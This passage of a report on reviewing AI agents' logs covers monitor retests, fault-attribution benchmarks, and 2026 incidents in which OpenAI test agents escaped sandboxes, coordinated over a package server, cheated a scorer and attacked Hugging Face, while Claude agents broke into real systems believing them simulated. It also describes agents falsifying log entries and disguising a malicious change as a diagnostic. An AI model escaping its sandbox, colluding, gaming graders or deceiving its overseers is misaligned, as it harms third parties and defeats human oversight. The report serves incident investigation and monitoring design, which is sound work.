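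A firm could have the monitor read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if the monitor flagged it either time. Based on Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents. It would nearly double the cost of running the monitor and produce more false alarms, and three incidents are too few to show how well it works in general.

If the logs can be read only once, whether that reading includes the agent's reasoning should depend on what the other records show. For an agent that sends email, the tool calls and the mail server's log contain most of what a reviewer needs, so the reasoning adds less. For an agent that analyses data and writes a report, the reasoning may be the only record that distinguishes a deliberate distortion from an honest error.

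### OpenAI's retest and the problem of hindsight

OpenAI's coding product Codex has a mode called auto-review, in which another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without this check. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives neither the number of runs nor a false-alarm rate.

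Auto-review is a preventive control, so the result is not direct evidence about reading logs. But a firm could run the same model over stored transcripts, which have the advantage of showing what happened next.

When both companies tested their systems, they already knew which transcripts contained an attack and roughly where it began, whereas a monitor in normal use has to find a few such transcripts among millions. Hindsight also makes it easy to count a vague flag as a success, even though the person on duty might have dismissed it. OpenAI staff had in fact investigated an alert in June about the agents' activity and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

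Anthropic's retest is more convincing in one respect, because the company tested a monitor it already had and reported a failure. It is less clear whether this monitor would have received the transcripts at all, since Anthropic acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards.

A fairer test would mix incident transcripts with many harmless ones, and the people who wrote the monitor's instructions would not know which were which. The results should include the share of incidents caught and the share of harmless runs flagged. Tests by outsiders also help. An employee of METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

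### How well models find known faults

Some benchmarks measure whether a model can find errors that people have already found. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 records of agents that answered research questions or repaired software, in which annotators marked 841 errors. In one record, an agent printed a whole file although its instructions allowed at most 500 characters. The reviewer model has to give both the step and the type of each error. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

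Later models did no better when they read each record in one go. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 named the right step and error type in 14.6% of its flags on research questions and 1.4% on software repairs. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 18.3% and 5.0%. When GPT-5.4 examined each step separately, with further checks on the run as a whole, its figures rose to 61.6% and 63.8%.

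Part of the problem is that some records are too long for a model to read whole. When Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read software records whole, they had to leave out the 22.6% that exceeded its input limit. Dividing a record into steps avoids this, but a reviewer model can then miss a pattern that no single step reveals, such as a search that the agent repeats without learning anything. Their method therefore also checks the whole run.

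The improvement deserves some caution, partly because all of the researchers work for Deepchecks, the company behind the step-by-step method. They also measured the share of flags that were right, not the share of errors the model found, so a model that flagged only the most obvious error in each record could score well. Still, the method's flags hit a faulty step 82% to 86% of the time, compared with about 29% for random flags, since 575 of the 1,987 steps in TRAIL contain an error.

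*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of runs in which a team of agents failed at a task. The reviewer model has to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method in 2025 found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

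*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent made the decisive error by leaving out a film while comparing the rankings, and at step 19 the team reported five shared films instead of six. To find the error, a reviewer has to check the second agent's comparison against the table.

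In their method, a model maps how each step used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their source and forward to their effects. It found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When records. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, without such a method. The models found the step in 43% to 52% of short records, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, which average 29 steps. The percentages for the longer records imply that only about 28 were tested, so a single record can shift a score by 3.6 points.

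| Benchmark | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, step and type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole record | 18.3% on research, 5.0% on software |
| TRAIL, step and type of error | GPT-5.4, whole record | 14.6% on research, 1.4% on software |
| TRAIL, step and type of error | GPT-5.4, step by step | 61.6% on research, 63.8% on software |
| Who&When, exact step | Best method in 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When, exact step | Five recent models | 43–52% on short records, 25–39% on long ones |
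| Who&When, exact step | Method of Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, exact step | Method of Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |

The high score on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, probably reflects easier faults. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted an error, and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the correct answer much more certain than a person's judgment after the fact, but an inserted error may stand out from the surrounding text. Even a model that read the whole record at once found the faulty step in about 70% of the 300 runs that Deng and colleagues used.

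A reviewer doesn't always need the exact step. With the model that scored 52.7%, a single reading of the whole Who&When record found the exact step in 17.9% of cases, but it came within three steps in 68.5%, almost as often as the elaborate method (71.7%). A person who reads the neighbouring steps could find many of these faults. The benefit is smaller than it seems, because three steps either side makes a range of seven, which covers most of a nine-step record.

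Some models seem to contain information about a fault that their answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 7B, as it processed the short records. The classifier found the faulty step in 48% of cases, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14%. A firm can use this method only if it can inspect the model's internals and has records with known faults to train the classifier on. The researchers did not test the method on the larger commercial models.

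None of these scores measures how often a reviewer model would catch misconduct. Most of the faults are honest mistakes, and every Who&When record comes from a failed run, so the reviewer model is given runs that are known to contain an error. Someone reviewing the March emails doesn't know whether there is an error, and most of the runs contain nothing wrong. The benchmarks are a better guide to investigations after an incident, when the investigator knows the outcome and wants to find where it began.

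### What task scores hide

Reading the log can also expose misconduct in runs that appear successful. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used AI models to help inspect the logs. Some agents had searched the Hugging Face platform for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights. A score based on the final answer doesn't show whether an agent solved the problem or looked up the solution.

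OpenAI found a similar case in its training records. It had asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in later training. OpenAI later had the reasoning reviewed and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

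A reviewer model that makes many errors can still reveal whether cheating is increasing during training. If it catches 60% of cheating throughout training and raises few false alarms, a doubling of cheating will double the number of flags. But if the agents' reasoning becomes less informative during training, the number of flags could fall while cheating increases.

UK AISI revised its cheating-detection monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on cases that people had found. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The counts are lower bounds only if the missed cases outnumber the remaining false alarms.

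### When the reviewer and the agent are related

Anthropic uses Claude models to review Claude agents, which is convenient because the company knows the models well and can run them on its own systems. But models from the same developer may share much of their training data, so the reviewer may misread a situation in the same way as the agent.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments offer some evidence of this. Researchers placed nine models at the point just before a harmful step in each incident and asked them whether the systems they were dealing with were real. In the transcripts of Mythos 5 and the internal research model, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 acknowledged that the systems were real least often, in at most about 22% of cases. Mythos 5.1 did so in about 65% and 79% of cases, respectively. Opus 4.8 also did the first reading in the offline monitor, so a tendency to mistake real systems for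 simulated ones may have contributed to the monitor's failure.

This evidence is indirect because the models answered from the agent's position, not as reviewers. Opus 4.8 also flagged half of Mythos 5's actions without the reasoning, so it could recognise them as dangerous. Even with the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions of Opus 4.7, a close relative.

The material a reviewer reads may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. A fresh copy of the same model can notice something the agent missed if it doesn't start from the agent's conclusions. However, removing the history also removes the user's instructions and any pattern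 that builds up over several steps.

A more recent model may also be a better choice, though not always. When researchers asked models right after a harmful step whether the preceding reasoning was biased, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 answered yes almost every time, while Mythos 5 did so in only about 23% of cases on its own transcript. Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos 5, also answered yes on that transcript nearly every time.

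Using another developer's model would avoid some of the shared training, but it would not fix a flaw in the instructions. Anthropic suspects that its live check blocked so few of the internal research model's actions partly because the check was told not to block the intended activities of a security exercise. Another company's model could easily make the same mistake if given the same instructions. To find out which change helps, a firm could test several reviewers on the same known incidents and harmless runs, varying the model, the instructions and the records one at a time.

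## Three large reviews of agent records in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI could test their monitors on real incidents only because people had already found those incidents in stored records. Three reviews from summer 2026 give the best evidence so far of how such searches go. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, used AI to reconstruct an attack on its servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, studies the OpenAI agents that carried out the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a search of old test runs for similar break-ins.

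### The July incident and its warnings

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, and had no permission to use the internet or to communicate. But they could install software from a shared package server, and they discovered that they could use it as a message board to leave notes for each other. Many agents were stuck, and according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model has ever solved.

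Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test can continue |
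| 4–5 July | The package server fails under the agents' traffic. Staff find an intruder with administrator's rights and take the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
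| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. One team had noticed the message board in May, and the staff who handled the June alert also knew about it, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used and restarted its tests, and the agents had a new board a day later. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

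The alert on 19 July concerned a separate break-in, in which agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

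Both companies had records of the attack by then, but they connected them only when they talked, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 55 days after the first warning inside OpenAI. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it knew what to look for when it tested this.

### The reviews side by side

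| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 17,600 recovered actions | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | 141,006 test runs, later 481 million transcripts |
| Main reader | GLM-5.2, on the company's own computers | GPT-5.6 Sol | AI agents, later a filter followed by Claude |
| Time | Hours for the first analysis | Six days on site | One day to find three incidents |
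| Cost | Not given | About $400,000 of AI use | Not given |
| Main finding | What the attacker did and touched | How about 1,200 agents communicated and some 700 joined the attack | Four break-ins that nobody had noticed |
| Main gap | Could not identify the attacker | Depended on OpenAI for every record | First search left out a set of transcripts |

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

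Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and several signals together revealed the break-in. To find out what the attacker had done, the company had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

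Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models for analysis, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

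METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI and could continue only because OpenAI gave it access without them. Firms that plan to have an AI model read their logs after a break-in should test this beforehand, because the most harmful runs are the most likely to trigger a filter.

On 28 July, Hugging Face released a longer technical timeline (Willison, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of 163 an hour over four and a half days. Hugging Face sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

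Hugging Face was fortunate to have these records. The agents had worked from a hacked sandbox belonging to a customer of another company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. It then matched those logs with its own. Without the sandbox logs, it would have had only its own records of the events. The reconstruction is incomplete because Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs and could decode most, but not all, of their encrypted commands. The number of actions is therefore probably higher than 17,600.

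The record of actions was good evidence of the damage but weaker evidence of who had attacked and why. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with security tests. The model involved could not be named in the first disclosure, and the later timeline refers to a single agent, whereas METR counted about 700.

Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions to the test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks had no solution. Access to the reasoning didn't settle the question either, since OpenAI had the same transcripts and still describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers.

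### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices during three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, which the team pieced together into about 6,000 files. There were also some 63,000 other messages. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' full written reasoning.

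Three people could not read all this in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work. The team searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. The model picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then examined the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports. The three people read the reports, checked some of the passages themselves and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

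METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of AI use for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, which is affordable after a serious incident but not for routine review.

The speed of the review also depended on OpenAI, which raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and finally to 400 million. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 twelve times would take about 33 hours at the first limit and just over three at the last. An outside investigator would struggle to get such high limits from anyone except the company under investigation.

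The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, a basic field of an audit trail. The team estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the date, for example in a reply from a website. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Most of the checks fell in stretches with many known times, so the estimates are probably less accurate elsewhere, and some events may be in the wrong order.

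One search for agents that tried to warn a person about the cheating or the attack found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. This is discouraging for the idea that agents could report on each other, although nobody had asked these agents to. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

### Tracing 100 messages

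On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of known steps in the attack, so nobody could say how much of the attack the transcripts covered.

To test the set of transcripts for completeness, as an auditor would, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team found transcripts for only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could trace 25% of them. The set therefore contained only about 25% to 30% of the relevant activity.

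METR had asked for broader records on 3 August. OpenAI replied that collecting them would take substantial time. It preferred to continue with the records the team already had, provided the report described the gap. After the tracing test showed how large the gap was, OpenAI assembled a fuller set and invited the team back.

The new set followed a much simpler rule and included all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the location of the message board. Outsiders can check such a rule more easily than a list of suspicious signs, and no one has to know in advance what the attack looked like.

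The team repeated the test with another 100 messages. The team found the exact action that had written 93 of them and attributed six more to agents in the set, leaving one unexplained. By the method auditors use for samples, one failure in 100 gives 95% confidence that agents in the set wrote more than 95% of the board's messages. But some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that the set covers a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

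The test starts from the main message board, so it can't reveal an agent that never wrote there. Agents also exchanged some files through other services. The board may be incomplete, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained rights that probably allowed them to delete messages, though METR considers it unlikely that they changed much. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, whose systems the team could not search directly. The actions that Hugging Face recovered would be a more independent starting point for the same test.

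The return visits gave the team more transcripts and changed its findings. After the first visit, the team could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, it understood the agents' reasoning better but was still unsure how sophisticated their cooperation had been. With the fuller set of transcripts, it could see who had written and read each message. It found that dozens or hundreds of agents had worked together on large projects to deceive the scorer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had grown out of one of these projects. It also found that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

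Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which METR found to be small-scale. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so METR does not discuss this difference.

### Errors of the analysis agents

METR says its own analysis agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the team asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong.

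The analysis agents also tended to adopt the view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had a second analysis agent check the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

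GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have caught any. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model, which it did only because of the safety filters. Its disclosure doesn't include how often that model erred.

The team did not have enough time to check the analysis fully. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and many passages were hard to understand out of context. For three of the twelve searches, including the one for agents that evaded security checks, the team could not read and use many of the results. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available.

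The team's independence was also limited. OpenAI set the period, agreed on the questions, and could remove anything confidential from the report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. It also acknowledges that, in choosing some of its wording, it considered the risk that other companies would stop inviting outsiders. The review did not cover the warnings in May or the quality of OpenAI's response, so the account of them above relies on OpenAI's own report.

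### The incident that Anthropic missed

Anthropic began its search on 23 July by looking for security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments open to the internet. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments.

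The earliest of these incidents happened in April. In the most serious one, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic began notifying the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, and it had informed the third by early September.

The figure of 141,006 covered only the runs that Anthropic's AI agents had identified as relevant. The agents had overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the overlooked set. A count of runs from Irregular's own records might have exposed the gap sooner.

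SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a run in January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack. It tried eight times to quit the task but had no way to do so. It then broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. Repeated attempts to quit are easy to search for, so a reviewer looking for them might have found this run without knowing about the break-in.

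Anthropic then ran its keyword filter for signs of internet access over about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with security. Claude read the 9.2 million that the filter selected, about 1.9% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The filter evidently worked on very different kinds of runs, but this is weak evidence of how many incidents the whole search would miss. Finding four out of four gives 95% confidence only that a search catches more than 47% of similar incidents, by the formula for planted cases. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search.

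### Anthropic's corrected diagnosis

Interpreting the transcripts took longer than finding them. In its report of 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the test setup was mainly at fault, rather than the models' conduct. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this.

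On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them continue, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real, and it describes their conduct as reckless. Anthropic also acknowledges that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The correction came largely from experiments. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the systems were real, it mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

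Another experiment undermined the most encouraging finding of the July report. Anthropic's internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers put the model back in the same situation, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. A transcript of one run therefore may not show what a model would do the next time.

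METR could not run such experiments on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked away its files. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators could use only the transcripts to explain the agents' behaviour.

Anthropic's second account may also change. The company corrected two details the next day, including the number of systems that the research model had entered. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can interview employees and see transcripts from outside the incident period, broader access than it had at OpenAI.

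### What set each search off

| Discovery | What led to it | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's own monitoring | About two days from the first commands to the end of access |
| OpenAI's role in that attack | An alert about a separate break-in, then contact with Hugging Face | Nine days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | OpenAI's public disclosure | Up to about three months |
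| Anthropic's fourth incident | Collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |

These searches were fast once they began. The long delays came before anyone looked, or while investigators waited for something that was not in the logs. Hugging Face was the only company whose own monitoring led directly to the attack in question, and even its analysis had to wait for a model that would process the evidence. METR's team lacked most of the relevant transcripts during two of its three visits.

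Outsiders may not hear about an incident even after it is discovered. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public.

Anthropic has urged other AI companies to search their old tests as it did. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. Companies could also run such searches on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for news of another company's incident. Anthropic did not need to know how OpenAI's agents had behaved to run its search, because any sign of internet access in a supposedly sealed test is worth investigating. If Anthropic had run the search every month, it could have found the January break-in within weeks, provided the search included the transcripts it overlooked in July.

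## Retention, privacy and legal duties

Anthropic could find the January break-in seven months later only because it still had the transcripts. Many records don't last that long. Brandy Wityak of LevelBlue told Help Net Security that logs begin to roll over as soon as an incident happens, with new entries replacing the oldest ones. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left a company and when, and they tend to disappear first. Evidence held only in a computer's memory is even more fragile, because anything the user does next may overwrite it.

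### How long records last

Default retention periods vary. In 2025, OpenAI kept data sent through its programming interface for 30 days by default. CloudTrail, which records administrative actions in Amazon's cloud, kept its event history for 90 days, and Microsoft 365 kept standard audit logs for 180 days. Customers can usually copy such records elsewhere, but they have to arrange this before the records expire. The table compares these three periods with the delays in earlier cases.

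| Event | Time until discovery | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days until the companies identified OpenAI's agents | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI agent opens files on an Australian government portal | 12 weeks until the agency received notice | Lost | Kept, with six days to spare | Kept |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | Lost | Lost | Lost |
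| Typical fraud in ACFE's study | 12 months | Start lost | Start lost | Start lost |

In a long fraud the latest entries survive, but the ones that show how it began are gone.

In the March example, the email to the press went out on 6 March. If the client asks about it on 6 April, a log with 30-day retention will have deleted the entry the day before. The reviewer also needs the grant log and the mail gateway's log, so a full review is possible only until the shortest of the three retention periods ends. If the gateway's log is kept for 180 days and the grant log for only 30, a reviewer in May can see that the email was sent but not whether anyone had approved it.

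Storing logs is cheap compared with reviewing them. Agents that produce 10 billion tokens of transcripts a day write about 40 gigabytes, at four characters per token. A year of transcripts is 14.6 terabytes, which would cost about $290 a month to store at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month. Privacy and security are better reasons than cost to delete logs early.

Once somebody reports an incident, the firm should suspend automatic deletion of every relevant log, including logs that its suppliers hold. Continuing to delete them can be a crime under Sarbanes-Oxley if the purpose is to obstruct a federal investigation. Wityak advises companies that postpone a security measure to write down the reason, what protects them in the meantime and when they will revisit it. A firm that chooses a short retention period should document the same things.

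### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

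These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. A firm that deleted its logs at six months would have lost the evidence of a break-in like Anthropic's fourth.

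An agent that summarises papers and sends emails is probably not a high-risk system, but one that screens job applicants would be. Even for a high-risk system, the retention duty covers only logs that the AI system generates. It does not cover the mail server's log, which reviewers can use to find emails missing from the agent's log.

Zhao points out that Article 12 of the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The article also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, so a firm could meet its wording with a plain text file that any administrator can edit.

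*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a different objection, that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from nobody exercising oversight, and a list of tool calls may show neither. In the March example, the list contains the click on "confirm" but not what was on the person's screen. Storing the screen's contents would help a reviewer a great deal, but it would also mean recording employees more closely.

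Two draft standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logging and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, may fill some of these gaps. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the Act, so that a company that follows the European standard can be presumed to comply. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on retention, log protection and privacy, but these can still change.

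### Unalterable storage or a trail of changes

US securities law is stricter about changes to records. Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers. Until 2023, they had to keep any electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), they can now use a system with a complete audit trail instead. The trail must include every change and deletion, the date and time of each, the identity of the individual responsible "if applicable", and anything else needed to authenticate the record and recreate the original.

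Firms had complained that unalterable storage was expensive and served only to satisfy the rule. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) acknowledges that SEC staff rarely asked for the unalterable copies, which were harder to retrieve than everyday business records, unless they suspected that someone had altered a record. Some firms wanted a looser duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", but the SEC preferred a result that examiners could test by asking a firm to produce the original of a deleted record.

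A firm that applied the rule to its agents' logs would face this choice:

| Situation | Unalterable storage | Audit trail of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to edit the entry for the press email | The edit fails | The edit succeeds, but the original remains recoverable |
| The agent's password ends up in the log | It stays until the retention period ends | Staff can remove it from everyday view, but not for good |
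| Staff search the log every day | They often need a second copy | They can use the same system |
| An administrator wants to hide an entry | The storage has to block administrators too | The administrator must have no control over the trail |
| The harness never logged an email | Nothing shows the omission | Nothing shows the omission |

A hash chain alone would satisfy neither option. If someone changed "press" to "paula", the chain would reveal the change but couldn't restore the original word, so the firm would also need a protected copy of the log. Being able to recover the original is useful for reviewing agents, because the client can learn from a broken chain that something happened to the March log but needs the original entry to answer the question about the email.

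The rule fits agents imperfectly in two other ways. The trail must cover automated changes, but the rule requires it to identify only individuals, so it might show that software changed a trade record without showing on whose behalf. The rule also doesn't require an audit trail for drafts, though a reviewer may need to see an agent's first attempt if a policy check blocked it and the agent reworded it.

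Its provisions on access would be easier to copy. An executive of the firm or an outside company must commit to giving regulators the records, and the firm must supply each record with its audit trail in a format that common software can read. The client in the March example could ask for similar terms in its contract. The rule may change again, since the SEC's spring 2026 agenda includes amendments to the record-keeping rule for broker-dealers, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*.

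### Deadlines in US state laws

Three states regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

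The reporting deadlines apply to grave incidents, so an unapproved email to a newspaper would not trigger them. They run from when the developer discovers or establishes the incident, not from when it happens, so a company that doesn't read its logs can go months after an incident without missing the deadline.

New York's 72-hour deadline leaves a developer very little time to work out what an agent did. METR's team spent twice as long at OpenAI. To meet the deadline, the developer needs transcripts with reliable timestamps, records of which model ran with which permissions, and a way to search them all at once. It should also record when each alert arrived and who read it, because otherwise nobody can check when the 72 hours began. The Illinois auditors will need records that cover the whole year, but a log that expires after 90 days would leave them with only the last quarter.

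### Drafts from NIST and the IETF

NIST's catalogue of security controls for computer systems includes controls on logging, and NIST is adapting it to AI through supplements called overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists one overlay for single agents and one for groups of agents, but both are still proposals. NIST replaced "Securing AI Systems" in the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A separate NIST draft on documenting AI covers models and datasets and leaves whole systems to later work, as Zhao notes. Its templates therefore don't cover the approval steps and permission rules that determine what an agent can do.

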